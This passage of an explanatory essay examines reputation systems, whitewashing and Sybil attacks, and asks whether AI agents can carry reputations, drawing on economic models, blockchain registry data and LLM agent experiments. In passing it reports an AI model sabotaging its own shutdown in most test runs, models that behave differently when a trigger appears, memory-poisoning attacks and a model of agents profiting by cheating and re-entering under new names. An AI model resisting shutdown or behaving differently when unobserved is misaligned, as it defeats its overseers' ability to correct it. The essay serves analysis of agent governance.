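Now divide the circle into M equal markets, each with its own monitor. Each monitor also exchanges messages with a central office, at a cost of ψC. The messages are short, because they contain only the names of cheats or the news that there are none. With the best choice of M, the total cost is

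√(φψD) × C^(3/2),

which is lower than the cost of a single monitor whenever φDC is greater than 16ψ.

With φ, ψ and D set to 1, a single monitor costs 2,500 for a circle of length 100, while five linked markets cost 1,000. If the circle becomes four times as long, the cost of a single monitor rises sixteenfold to 40,000. The linked system grows to ten markets, each twice as long as before, and its cost rises eightfold to 8,000. The cost of linked groups still grows faster than the circle, but more slowly than the cost of a single monitor.

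Better communication lowers ψ and favours the linked system, while better monitoring at a distance lowers φ and favours the single monitor. But easier communication has not made distant cheats easy to spot. Dixit notes that even eBay, where ratings reach every user at once, had to adopt more formal controls as it grew.

Dixit assumes that the money spent on monitoring buys perfect accuracy, so the calculation leaves out false reports. It also leaves out favouritism. When a local trader and a foreigner have a dispute, the local monitor has to decide who cheated whom, and may side with a neighbour. Dixit suggests letting a foreign observer sit in on the hearing, and admits that a system of appeals may be necessary.

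## Why a name must be hard to replace

The diamond exchanges posted a cheat's photograph next to his name, which made it hard for him to return under another one. Most online communities identify members only by name, and anyone with a spare email address can get a new one. Dropping a damaged identity and returning under a new one is called whitewashing. It defeats reputation even when everyone sees what happened and reports it truthfully, because the record stays with the abandoned name.

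### Four kinds of identity

When a community asks who someone is, it may want to know any of four things:

| What a member has | What it tells the others | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A lasting name | The same party acted under this name before | Whether the party has other names |
| A legal identity | Whom to sue or report to the police | How the person has behaved here |
| Proof of being one person only | The person has no second membership | Who the person is |
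| Proof of being human | A person, not a program, holds the account | How many accounts that person holds |

Reputation depends on a lasting name that is hard to replace. Tying the name to a legal identity is one way to make it hard to replace, but there are others. Ford and Strauss, two computer scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argue that people usually escape responsibility online because they can throw their identities away, not because they are anonymous. A chess player who has used the same nickname for ten years has a lot to lose, even if no opponent knows her real name. Some communities can't ask for real names, such as a support group for people with AIDS, which would lose many of its members if it did.

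Proof of being human does much less for reputation than one might expect, because it keeps out programs but still lets a person who passes the test fifty times have fifty accounts. Proof that each account belongs to a different person would prevent this, and personhood credentials aim to provide it without revealing who the person is.

### Ratings in place of acquaintance

Websites that bring strangers together have tried to replace acquaintance with ratings. On eBay, buyers and sellers comment on each other after a sale, and anyone can read the comments. In principle this removes the limit on group size, because a buyer no longer needs to know someone who knows the seller.

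Early users took the comments seriously. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, mention a buyer whose purchase went wrong. The seller sent him a cheque for more than the price and asked him not to leave a negative comment. Two early studies of eBay prices found that negative comments lowered what sellers could charge for some products, but neither found a clear effect of positive ones.

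Those studies compared different sellers, who may have differed in more than their comments. Paul Resnick and colleagues therefore ran a field experiment, published in 2006, with a single established seller of vintage postcards. He sold matched lots under his usual name and under new names. Buyers were willing to pay about 8 percent more when he used his usual name. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) cites the experiment as evidence that sellers with strong histories can charge more.

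This premium also measures what a seller loses by whitewashing. Someone who sells $1,000 worth of postcards a month would lose roughly $80 a month until the new name earned a comparable reputation. That is enough to discourage petty cheating, but not to stop a seller who can take $5,000 in advance payments and disappear.

Ratings have also become less informative. Hu and colleagues note that nearly all Airbnb listings have between 4.5 and 5 stars, and that much of the rise in online ratings reflects laxer standards rather than better service. One reason people rate leniently is that they fear retaliation. eBay's founder had to urge users to leave negative comments when sellers deserved them, apparently because users expected negative comments in return. If a careless host and an excellent one both have 4.8 stars, guests can't tell from the ratings which one to avoid. So observability, q,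 can be low even when every rating is public.

### Why newcomers pay for other people's cheating

eBay allowed users to change their names and moved their comments to the new one. But a user could also register again with a different email address and leave the comments behind.

Friedman and Resnick describe what this does to a community. A woman told an online group for people with eating disorders that she had one too, along with an abusive boyfriend. When members found out that she was lying, they drove her away. She then joined a group for survivors of sexual abuse, which also banished her, and later another group, where she claimed to be dying of AIDS. In a separate case, a girl who said she was 15 deceived a group of about 400 parents of premature babies for months. Afterwards, members agreed to let a coordinator verify that they had premature babies, and the suspicion put off some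 innocent newcomers.

To find out whether a community could avoid this suspicion, Friedman and Resnick modelled a large population whose members meet in random pairs. If both partners cooperate, each gets 1. If both cheat, each gets 0. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the partner gets −1. Everyone can see the complete history of every name. In each period, a fraction α of the population leaves and the same number of newcomers arrive.

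When nobody can change names, people can refuse to cooperate with anyone who cheated in the previous period, and nearly everyone cooperates. This stops working when new names are free, because a cheat can collect the payoff of 2 for cheating, change names and meet partners who welcome him as a newcomer.

The solution is to make newcomers pay dues. Whenever a newcomer meets a veteran in good standing, the newcomer cooperates and the veteran sometimes cheats. In a large population where people rarely make mistakes, the veteran has to cheat with probability

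1/((1 − α)(2 − α))

to make whitewashing unprofitable. If a tenth of the population leaves each period, veterans must cheat newcomers in about 58 percent of their meetings. The average payoff per period is then

1 − α/(2 − α),

which comes to 0.947, compared with 1 under full cooperation.

In practice, dues are usually milder than this. Some eBay sellers waited for a newcomer's cheque to clear before posting the goods, but sent them to established buyers at once. When strangers traded cards for the game *Magic*, the one without a reputation had to send his cards first.

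Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement can do noticeably better than dues, which transfer something from newcomers to veterans, if the population is large and people occasionally make mistakes. Veterans must be sufficiently better off than newcomers, or people would gain by cheating and coming back as newcomers. Dues create that gap with the least waste because veterans receive part of what newcomers lose. Having newcomers start with small deals among themselves wastes more, because nobody gains from their caution.

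A community could instead charge dues only after a period in which somebody cheated. That would spare newcomers if cheating were rare, but in a large population somebody will make a mistake in almost every period, so newcomers would nearly always have to pay.

The size of the loss depends on turnover. If only one percent of the population leaves each period, the group loses about half a percent of its potential earnings to dues. A small community with a stable membership therefore loses much less by being suspicious of newcomers than an open forum with new arrivals every hour. *Avoiding Whitewashing in Unstructured Peer-to-Peer Resource Sharing Network* (2013) cites a later result by Feldman and colleagues that communities should punish newcomers only when turnover is high.

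In the model from *Social Norms for Online Communities* (2011), giving new members a better starting reputation raised the community's welfare but also made whitewashing (rejoining under a new name to escape a bad reputation) more attractive.

### What a new name has to cost

Dues and the price of a name can substitute for each other. Suppose that a cheat gains g and that a new name costs F. Newcomers lose 2 per period for three periods, beginning in the period after the cheating, and people value each period at 0.9 of the one before. The dues then cost the cheat

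2 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729) ≈ 4.9,

and cheating pays if

g > F + 4.9.

If names are free, these dues deter someone who could gain 4 by cheating, but not someone who could gain 10. To deter the second person, the community could charge 5.1 for a name or extend the dues from three periods to eight. But even permanent dues of this size can't deter anyone who stands to gain more than 18, because losing 2 in every future period is equivalent to losing 18 today. Honest newcomers also have to pay these dues.

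An entry fee wastes less than dues because somebody receives the money, but it hurts some people more than others. In an example from Friedman and Resnick, a fee hurts a poor member a hundred times as much as a wealthy one, so a fee high enough to keep the wealthy honest would exclude the poor.

One proposal is to give each person a single free name for each community, with no public link to their legal identity. Members would trust people who used such a name and refuse to cooperate with anyone who didn't. Newcomers would then not have to earn trust first, and cooperation could be nearly complete. But somebody must make sure nobody gets two names in the same community.

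### One party with many names

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) examined how hard it is to ensure this among strangers on a computer network. In a Sybil attack, one party runs many identities at once that appear to be independent, whereas whitewashing needs only one name at a time. Ben could set up twenty accounts on a neighbourhood website and have all of them report that he returned Carla's ladder in perfect condition.

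Without a central authority, the only direct way to show that two distant accounts belong to different parties is to give them a task that one party could not do alone. For example, a website might ask each new account to solve a puzzle that keeps an ordinary computer busy for an hour. Douceur found several ways such tests fail. Someone with 500 times the computing power of the weakest member can pass as 500 members. And unless all accounts take the test at the same time, one computer can pass it for any number of accounts, one after another.

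Letting existing members vouch for new ones doesn't help either. If a newcomer needs ten members to vouch for them, ten conspirators can admit as many invented members as they like. Even one attacker with an ordinary computer can exploit the rule if members test newcomers at different times. In a network of 1,000 honest members, the attacker can approach them ten at a time, using a different name for each group, and end up with 100 accepted names.

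Douceur concluded that Sybil attacks are always possible without a central authority, except under unrealistic conditions. An authority prevents these attacks only if it can tell people apart, and *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur offered no method for ensuring that each party receives exactly one identity.

His result concerns parties who know each other only through messages. He left direct physical connections out of the model because they would already identify the party at the other end. The ranchers of Shasta County did not need an authority to tell them that Frank Ellis was one man. A small community that meets in person is therefore well protected, but one that exists only online lacks that protection, even if it has just forty members.

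### Scores that invented members cannot raise

Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that if a community can't keep invented members out, no symmetric method of calculating reputation can ignore them. A method is symmetric, as Traupman explains, if relabelling the members leaves their reputations unchanged. Only the pattern of ratings counts, and nobody's opinion has special weight because of who they are. Averaging everyone's star ratings, for example, is a symmetric method.

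Suppose Anna has the best score on the street. Ben invents a complete copy of the street, with one false neighbour for every real one and the same ratings between them. The false Anna has the same pattern of ratings as the real Anna, so a symmetric method must give them the same score. Ben now controls a name that ties for first place. The only symmetric method he can't exploit gives everyone the same score, which would be useless.

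The theorem does not apply when a score depends on who is asking. Cheng and Friedman gave conditions under which such scores can resist Sybil attacks, for instance by following chains of trust outwards from the person asking. In *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) propose stricter conditions for networks whose members do work for each other.

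*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) uses this approach to limit payments between AI agents. Each participant sets how much it will risk on each of the others, and a payment can go through only along a chain of these limits. Suppose two honest agents each trust a swindler with up to $10, and the swindler creates four more identities that trust each other with $1,000 apiece. The honest agents still can't lose more than $20 between them, because any payment to the new identities uses up part of the original $20. In tests with up to 10,000 invented identities, losses stayed within the limit. But the system has to start with participants that everyone assumes are honest, and the honest agents can still lose the $20.

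Ordinary gossip has much the same protection. When Anna wants to know about Ben, she asks people she knows, so praise from a thousand invented neighbours doesn't affect her decision. She becomes vulnerable to fake praise if the street's residents replace these conversations with a public score.

### When an agent is better off cheating

AI agents make it easier for one person to run many names. Someone with twenty false accounts has to write messages for each and keep their stories consistent, but software can do both around the clock. If newcomers only have to wait out a probation period, an operator can prepare a hundred accounts at once and always have a trusted one in reserve. Entry requirements that take real work or money are harder to avoid in this way.

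*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) studies what happens when an agent can easily replace its name. (It assumes that the same party stays behind the name until then; ensuring this is a separate difficulty with AI agents.) The agent sells a service and handles its customers' money. How much business it attracts depends on its average score and the length of the track record behind that score. If it is honest, it earns a fee on this business. It can instead steal a larger share once, lose its reputation, pay to re-enter the market and start again as a near-unknown.

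A better reputation gives the agent more to lose, but also more to steal. When reputations change slowly, the temptation to cheat grows with reputation if

θ > f/(1 − β).

Here θ is the share of the business the agent can steal, f is its fee, and β is how much it values the next period relative to this one. The right-hand side is the value of earning the fee forever.

In their standard example, the agent can steal 70 percent of the business it handles or earn a fee of 6 percent. Re-entering the market costs 0.05, on a scale where the largest possible amount of business is 1. If β is 0.9, the two choices are worth the following:

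| Business per period | Value of staying honest | Value of cheating once and restarting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.165 |
| 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.655 |

The agent is honest while it is small and steals once it handles more than about 45 percent of the maximum. Customers who chose it for its excellent record are the ones who lose their money. If re-entry were free, the agent would do better by cheating at every size. But with β at 0.95, future fees are worth twice as much, and the agent never gains by cheating in this example.

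One remedy is a deposit that the agent forfeits if it cheats. In one set of calculations, Gatta and colleagues found that a large enough deposit completely removed the temptation to cheat. But the agent can't use this money for anything else, so honest business becomes less profitable. In the model, honest agents then put the same effort or less into their work.

They also compared an agent that must start again under a new name with one that keeps its name but gets a lower score. Cheating generally benefited the agent in fewer situations when it had to start again, because it also lost its long track record. A community that lets known cheats keep part of their standing may therefore encourage more cheating than one that makes them start over.

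The model is purely theoretical and assumes that whoever controls the agent calculates correctly. It shows that a good record can be a reason for caution when its owner can abandon it, but not how often real agents will do so.

### A registry where anyone can be a reviewer

In some markets, agents can already get names almost for free. ERC-8004 is a standard for public registries on Ethereum and other blockchains. Anyone can register an agent, and anyone except the agent's owner or operator can rate it. The first registry opened in January 2026. By October, blockchain markets for AI agents had more than 550,000 registered identities, according to Zhang and colleagues.

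*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. Most of the 173,473 identities were placeholders. Only 3 percent of those on Ethereum, 4 percent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 percent on Base had a valid registration file that listed at least one service.

A few thousand addresses had written all of the roughly 155,000 ratings. On BNB Smart Chain, just 76 addresses had written more than 29,000 of them, an average of 387 each. To look for Sybil attacks, Xiong and colleagues traced where each reviewer's first funds came from and flagged reviewers who shared a source. They then removed the ratings from flagged reviewers and checked what remained:

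| Blockchain | Ratings | Reviewers | Reviewers flagged | Rated agents | Rated agents left with no ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 3,058 | 618 | 73.5% | 1,559 | 15.8% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 29,444 | 76 | 59.2% | 4,310 | 77.9% |
| Base | 122,798 | 3,073 | 90.6% | 28,592 | 86.8% |

Across the three blockchains, about 82 percent of rated agents lost every rating they had. The share was much lower on Ethereum than on the other two, partly because flagged reviewers wrote only 41 percent of its ratings.

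A shared source of funds does not prove that two reviewers are the same party, since one company might legitimately pay for several accounts. But the largest groups also behaved like scripts, moving through long lists of agents and giving the same scores with the same labels.

Even without considering who funded whom, there is evidence that the ratings are poor. Most reviewers had probably never been customers. At least 98.7 percent of ratings on each blockchain included neither proof of payment nor a reference to a task. During the study period, 93.8 percent of reviewers on Base made no payments of the type needed to buy an agent's services in digital dollars.

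Manipulating a score cost almost nothing. The median price of submitting a rating was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and about a quarter of a cent on Base, and one top rating was enough to lift the median agent above 90 out of 100. The registry also accepts almost any number as a rating, so a single reviewer can outweigh everyone else. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero.

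The designers of ERC-8004 did warn against using the unfiltered average, and they expected other developers to build systems for judging the reviewers. Xiong and colleagues found that those systems did not yet exist, but did not establish whether anyone had lost money by trusting a false score. The sums were small. The median agent on Base received payments of only 70 cents, so most customers had little reason to check a rating and most swindlers had little to gain.

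Xiong and colleagues recommend accepting a rating only if it refers to a real transaction, and limiting the combined influence of reviewers who share a source of funds. New names would still be almost free to create under these rules, but a hundred of them would have little more influence than one.

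## Whether an AI agent can have a reputation of its own

Even if a registry gave every AI agent one permanent name and accepted ratings only from real customers, a customer still wouldn't know whether an agent behaves like the one that earned the ratings. The agent's operator, the party that runs it, may have replaced the model inside it since the ratings were given. People seldom have this worry about each other, since the neighbor who asks for a drill today is the same person who damaged someone's ladder before.

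Hu and colleagues argued in May 2026 that, for this and related reasons, reputation cannot govern agents built on language models, no matter how good the registry is. Some of their premises are much stronger than others, so it helps to assess each one separately.

### The case against rating agents

The argument has six steps:

1. Reputation works as a loop, in which the community's judgement of a party rewards or punishes that party and warns others.
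2. The loop needs eight conditions, which the table below lists.
3. People meet these conditions because they have bodies, which last, suffer and are hard to duplicate.
4. Agents have swappable parts, a changeable persona, detachable memory and free copying. Between them, these four features break all eight conditions.
5. Punishing the people behind agents will stop working as agents delegate more and more of their work to other agents.
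6. Communities should therefore restrict and monitor agents in advance instead of rating them afterwards.

| Condition | What it requires | What breaks it in an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent identity | The rated party lasts, so old ratings still apply | Swappable parts, free copying |
| Costly identity | A new name is expensive | Swappable parts, free copying |
| Behavioural continuity | Past conduct predicts future conduct | Swappable parts, changeable persona |
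| Iteration | The same party comes back for more dealings | Swappable parts, changeable persona |
| Observability | Others see the conduct or hear reliable reports of it | Swappable parts, changeable persona |
| Memory | The party and the community both remember | Detachable memory, free copying |
| Sanction sensitivity | A bad name hurts | Detachable memory, free copying |
| Social learning | Others see the punishment and take note | Detachable memory, free copying |

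An agent consists of a model, standing instructions, tools, a memory store and the software that connects them, which together make up its configuration. An operator can replace any part without changing the agent's name. Hu and colleagues cite a 2025 index of AI agents in which most products relied on three families of models (GPT, Claude and Gemini), so agents with different names can run on the same model. One name can also conceal a team of agents.

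The persona is just as easy to change. In one cited study, telling a model to play a particular character made its output up to six times as toxic. Personas can also drift unintentionally, and some models behave well in tests but differently when a trigger appears in real use. An agent's past behavior may therefore be a poor guide to how it will behave later.

An agent's memory is detachable because its model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. What the agent retains about past dealings sits in a separate store, which its operator can wipe and an attacker can falsify. One attack planted false memories in 98.2 percent of attempts, using only ordinary queries. Hu and colleagues imagine a "virtual jail" in which an operator tells an agent that it has been punished. The agent may produce a convincing apology, but it retains nothing from the punishment after the operator clears the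 conversation.

Finally, an operator can delete an agent with a bad reputation and start an identical one under a new name within seconds. In Friedman and Resnick's model, most cooperation survives when anyone can easily take a new name, as long as turnover is low and newcomers accept worse treatment at first. Hu and colleagues therefore overstate their case when they write that cooperation collapses under these conditions.

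They also think ratings do harm, because a high score encourages people to give an agent more important work. An agent could complete thousands of tiny jobs honestly in a few hours and then cheat on a large one.

### An agent whose model changes overnight

Suppose an agent that checks contracts has got 190 of 200 jobs right, and its operator then switches to a cheaper model that is right only 60 percent of the time. The agent's average will stay above 90 percent for about another 33 jobs, of which about 13 will go wrong. A longer record ought to reassure customers, but it hides the change for longer. If the agent had done 2,000 jobs with the same success rate before the switch, its average would stay above 90 percent for about 333 more, of which about 133 would go wrong.

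Hu and colleagues are therefore right that the record no longer predicts anything useful. But the operator of the contract checker chose the cheaper model, and stands to lose customers for it even if the agent itself learns nothing. Restaurant owners choose their chefs with care for a similar reason. If they hire a worse one, the old reviews mislead diners for a while, but then the diners blame the restaurant.

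Blame is harder to assign when the company that supplies the model updates it without telling the operator. The operator did not choose the change and may not notice it. Still, the operator can run regular tests or switch suppliers, and customers can't do either for it.

### Copies of an agent

Copying sometimes makes an agent easier to judge. If a thousand copies of the contract checker have identical configurations, each copy's record is good evidence about the others. If each copy does ten jobs a day, together they produce 10,000 observations in a day, while a human reviewer who checked two contracts per working day would need about twenty years to produce as many.

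Near-identical copies are a problem for agent reputations. Someone can imitate a trusted agent closely enough to pass for it, change whatever they like, and offer the result under a new name, a practice Hu and colleagues call fork laundering. The imitation benefits from resembling the original, but its record shows none of the complaints made against the original.

It is also unclear whom to punish. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates this with identical twins, one of whom always gets the blame for what either does. If the other twin doesn't care about her sister, punishing her sister won't deter her. If both twins are content as long as either gets what she wants, one will gladly take the blame for the other, and only punishing both will work. A sanction must therefore reach everything that shares the same goal, and with a swarm of copies, people may not know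 which ones do.

Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when told they have no other copies. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that resisted shutdown did so more often when their instructions mentioned that no other copy existed. Deleting one copy out of a thousand may therefore be a weak threat, while refusing to deal with all thousand is a serious one, at least to the operator who earns money from them.

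### Companies have no bodies either

A company can have a reputation, so reputation doesn't require a body. Customers can keep relying on a company's name even after its staff, managers and owners have all changed.

Hu and colleagues reply that a company's reputation ultimately depends on human bodies, because shareholders lose money, executives face prosecution and employees lose their jobs. Legal history supports them. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan on nonhuman legal persons, including Roman associations, modern corporations, Hindu idols and rivers. She argues that for two thousand years these have acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace.

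But this reply undermines the conclusion it is meant to defend. If a company can have a working reputation because people stand behind it, so can an agent with a principal, because the one who suffers from a bad reputation doesn't have to be the one who has it.

The theory of reputation requires bad conduct to lead to a loss for whoever can change that conduct, but it doesn't require anyone to suffer. In Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, cheats disappear because they earn less than others, and no player feels ashamed. If an AI agent loses business, its operator has a reason to fix or withdraw it, whether or not the agent remembers why.

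### When agents hire other agents

Hu and colleagues expect this support from principals to fade in three stages. Today, most services have an identifiable operator. As agents hire other agents, the human at the top takes the blame for decisions they barely understood or controlled. Eventually there may be no principal, as with abandoned agents that keep running or agents that pay for computing from their own digital wallets.

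The middle stage shows that blame can deter even when it is unfair. A householder who hires a builder holds the builder responsible for the electrician's work, even if the builder knows nothing about wiring, so builders choose their electricians carefully. The same pressure applies to a chain of agents. Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, points out that if three agents in a chain are each right 85 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the final result is right only about 61 percent of the time. A principal who is held responsible for the other 39 percent will want to shorten the chain or check the work. If nobody holds the principal responsible, the customer bears the errors and the chain can grow.

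Arbel and colleagues have better reasons to doubt that holding principals responsible is enough. A principal may be abroad, dead or bankrupt. Even a careful one can't foresee every decision an agent will make, and monitoring them all would cost more than the agent saves. They compare relying on principals' liability to holding Wal-Mart alone liable when an employee goes on a murderous rampage. This is a good argument for sanctioning agents as well as principals, but it doesn't show that sanctions on principals fail.

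Hu and colleagues are right about the last stage. If nobody owns an agent, nobody suffers for its bad reputation. They cite real examples of such agents but don't estimate how common they are, so their claim that the web is heading this way is a forecast. A small community can also refuse to deal with ownerless agents. Refusing works for loans and purchases, which need the community's consent, but it doesn't stop an agent from spreading rumours about members.

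### Agents that gossip

If agents could not respond to reputation, they should behave the same whether or not others hear about their conduct. Two sets of experiments have tested this.

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents play the donation game and instructed them to maximise their own long-term payoff. A favour reduced the donor's payoff by 1 and raised the recipient's by 5. No pair met twice, and only the donor and the recipient saw what the donor did.

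In the baseline, news of a refusal went no further. In the other version, called ALIGN, the recipient posted a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. Agents could read all earlier messages before deciding whether to help. Zhu and colleagues ran each version five times with each of eight models:

| Model | Favours granted without gossip | Favours granted with gossip |
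|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

Further tests suggest that some of these models were responding to incentives, not just imitating polite people. In theory, cooperation can last in this game if an agent gives the next round at least c/b, or 0.2, of the weight it gives the present one. When Zhu and colleagues lowered this weight from 0.99 to 0.1, the reasoning version of DeepSeek went from granting every favour to granting none, and o4-mini fell from 98 percent to 1 percent. GPT-4o Mini kept granting every favour, so its generosity probably had little to do with reputation.

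Reasoning models also mostly refused to help when they knew which round would be the last, even with gossip. A good reputation is useless in the last round, so there is no reason to protect it in the round before, and so on back to the first round.

Gossip still worked fairly well when some agents lied. Zhu and colleagues added two agents that always cheated, praised each other and slandered everyone else. With most models, the regular agents still earned more than these two, because they compared the gossip with their own experience. Replacing the messages with a 1 or 0 did more damage. Cooperation dropped sharply when the agents had no agreed meaning for the numbers, and even with an agreed meaning, several models did worse than with full messages. This fits the theory of standing, since a 0 can't show whether a refusal was justified.

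*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents RepuNet, a system in which agents can also choose their partners. The twenty agents, all running on GPT-4o mini, had fixed profiles that made some public-spirited and others selfish. After each meeting, an agent wrote an assessment of its partner and of its own standing, and decided whether to gossip and whether to stay in contact.

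The agents faced three situations. In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators got 3 each and two cheats got 1 each, while a cheat who met a cooperator got 5 and left the cooperator with nothing. In the energy scheme, agents chose whether to put up with some inconvenience to reduce everyone's demand for power. In the investment game, one agent handed money to another, who doubled it and could then break the agreement about how to share it. Ren and colleagues ran each situation five times and measured cooperation over the last five rounds:

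| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy scheme | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Assessments without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip without assessments | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Gossip was decisive in ALIGN but nearly irrelevant in RepuNet, probably because ALIGN's agents never met the same partner twice and had no other source of information, while RepuNet's twenty agents met repeatedly and could remember who had cheated them. Most of RepuNet's success is therefore evidence for direct reciprocity and choice of partners, not for indirect reciprocity. RepuNet's gossip also did little to warn agents, since about 90 percent of it in the energy scheme was positive.

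Neither experiment allowed the failures that most worry Hu and colleagues. No agent could change its name, copy itself or have its model replaced partway through, and the software restored each agent's memories before every move. Hu and colleagues make the same point about RepuNet, which they think confirms only that reputation works when its preconditions hold. *Beyond the Tragedy of the Commons*, an earlier version of the RepuNet study by Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), also notes that the experiments did not mix agents running on different models, which might judge the same conduct differently.

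That concession weakens Hu and colleagues' argument more than they admit. They argue that frozen parameters and the lack of a body make agents insensitive to sanctions. ALIGN's agents also had frozen parameters and no bodies, yet they responded to the prospect of a bad reputation because the information was in front of them when they decided. An operator can supply that information every time. In *Synergy*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe an agent system that carries notes, skills and relationships from one session to the next so that the agent can build up a track record. The operator can still edit those notes, so the remaining argument is mainly about who controls the agent's name and the system behind it. A model that responds this closely to incentives might also abandon a damaged name if it could, but agents could not do so in either experiment.

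### Ratings that expire

If a new model makes old ratings misleading, one remedy is to discard them. Mittal proposes that agents advertise their abilities with evidence and an expiry date. For example, an agent might claim to summarise a certain type of clause with 91 percent reliability, and name the test that showed this, the version of its model and an expiry date thirty days away. If the version changes before then, the evidence lapses and the agent must provide new evidence.

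This would have protected the contract checker's customers if its operator had reported the change. But an operator who switches to a cheaper model to save money has good reason to hide it, so Mittal also wants customers to slip in tasks whose answers they already know. An agent that is right 95 percent of the time has a 77 percent chance of passing five such tasks in a row, while one that is right 60 percent of the time has only an 8 percent chance. A large customer can easily add five tasks, but they are a nuisance for someone with a single contract, so customers would need to share the results. The proposal also depends on agents having lasting names and on tasks having checkable answers, and Mittal has not tried it on a live network.

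Hu and colleagues suggest a stricter approach that would cryptographically tie an agent's identity to its configuration, so that any change to the model, instructions, tools or memory resets its reputation. Taken literally, this would leave an agent with no reputation, because its memory changes with every conversation. They acknowledge that someone must decide which changes count, but offer no rule for deciding. A new model clearly should count and a new diary entry should not, but a new instruction is harder to classify because it could correct a spelling mistake or tell the agent to deceive customers.

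Expiry also weakens the incentive to behave well. If an agent's record will lapse on the thirtieth of the month, its operator loses little by cheating on the twenty-ninth. To preserve that incentive, blame has to attach to something that outlasts the agent's configuration.

### A memory that belongs to the community

Hu and colleagues require both the agent and the community to remember what happened, but a reputation can depend mostly on the community's memory. Ben's neighbours can refuse to lend to him even if he has forgotten the ladder.

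Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, built such a memory, called Cairn. Before using a tool, a data source or another agent, an agent looks up what others have reported about it, and afterwards it files a rating between 0 and 1 with its reasons. Ratings lose half their weight every three days. If n is the total weight that remains and S is the sum of the weighted ratings, the score is

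w × (S + 1)/(n + 2) + (1 − w)/2, where w = n/(n + 3).

An agent without ratings scores 0.5, and w measures how much evidence there is. A single rating of zero lowers the score only to 0.46, so one liar can do little harm. Ten perfect ratings on the same day raise it from 0.5 to 0.82. If nobody rates the agent again, the score falls to 0.72 after three days and 0.63 after six.

The rapid forgetting is useful when a model is changed without notice, because old evidence soon stops outweighing new failures. In simulations, Cairn detected 95 percent of agents that gave correct answers at first and wrong ones later. But once other agents stop using a bad one, its score quickly drifts back towards 0.5, and it falls again only after somebody has another bad experience. A three-day memory would be strange for human reputations, since families in Shasta County worried about their names for generations.

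Cairn works only while most raters are honest. Slander does little damage while slanderers are a clear minority, but as they approach half of the raters, the system starts to rate nearly every honest agent as untrustworthy. Because new names are so easy to create, slanderers may not find it difficult to become the majority.

Chard and colleagues also compared Cairn with "karma", the points that AI agents earn from each other's votes on the social platform Moltbook. They took three comments from each of the 5,000 most active commenters and had a language model rate them. The ratings had almost no relationship with karma (a correlation of 0.02). The median agent in the worst-rated group had 117 karma points, and the median agent in the best-rated group had 116. A second model gave largely similar ratings. This shows that karma is a poor guide to the quality of comments. It doesn't show that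 the ratings measure honesty, because neither model checked whether agents kept their promises.

### A company owned by people and run by AIs

Arbel and colleagues want the law to create a party that can be held accountable. They distinguish two meanings of identifying an agent. Thin identity connects each of the agent's actions to a responsible human. Thick identity picks out the set of AI systems that pursue the same goals, so that a penalty falls on the systems that caused the harm. Thick identity is hard to establish because agents merge, split and replace their own parts.

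Their solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. It would work as follows:

1. People register the company and disclose that they own it. It can hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued.
2. The owners give an AI manager a secure digital certificate. The company has legally done something only if the action carries this certificate.
3. The manager can give other AI systems limited permission to act, for example to spend up to a certain amount.
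4. If the company causes harm, it pays damages out of its own money, which it also needs for computing power.

The certificate and the register provide thin identity, and thick identity is supposed to emerge over time. A manager that gives broad powers to a system with different goals risks losing the company's money, so it has a reason to choose carefully. Companies whose managers choose badly run out of money and disappear. The surviving companies should act as if they had a single set of goals, whatever models they contain, and should avoid harm because it is expensive.

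An A-corp would restore much of what Hu and colleagues find missing, including a lasting name and something to lose. They call it a constructive complement to their argument. The idea has also reached Argentina's Congress, where the government sent a bill on 29 May 2026 to create "Automated Companies" run entirely by AI agents, according to *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026).

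The argument for thick identity is a prediction about a market that does not exist yet. Selection between companies takes time, and badly run ones can do a lot of harm before they go bankrupt. An A-corp with $500 in the bank also has little reason to avoid $50,000 worth of damage, unless the law requires more capital or makes its owners pay. Arbel and colleagues would hold owners responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented, but that may be hard to prove when the company was designed to run without them. Rajagopalan considers legal personhood neither necessary nor sufficient. An A-corp does without the officeholders who used to be questioned and replaced under the law.

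### What a community should rate

A community can attach a record to an agent's name, to its configuration or to its principal:

| Subject of the record | What the record is good for | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's name | Finding earlier dealings | The operator can change what is behind the name or abandon it |
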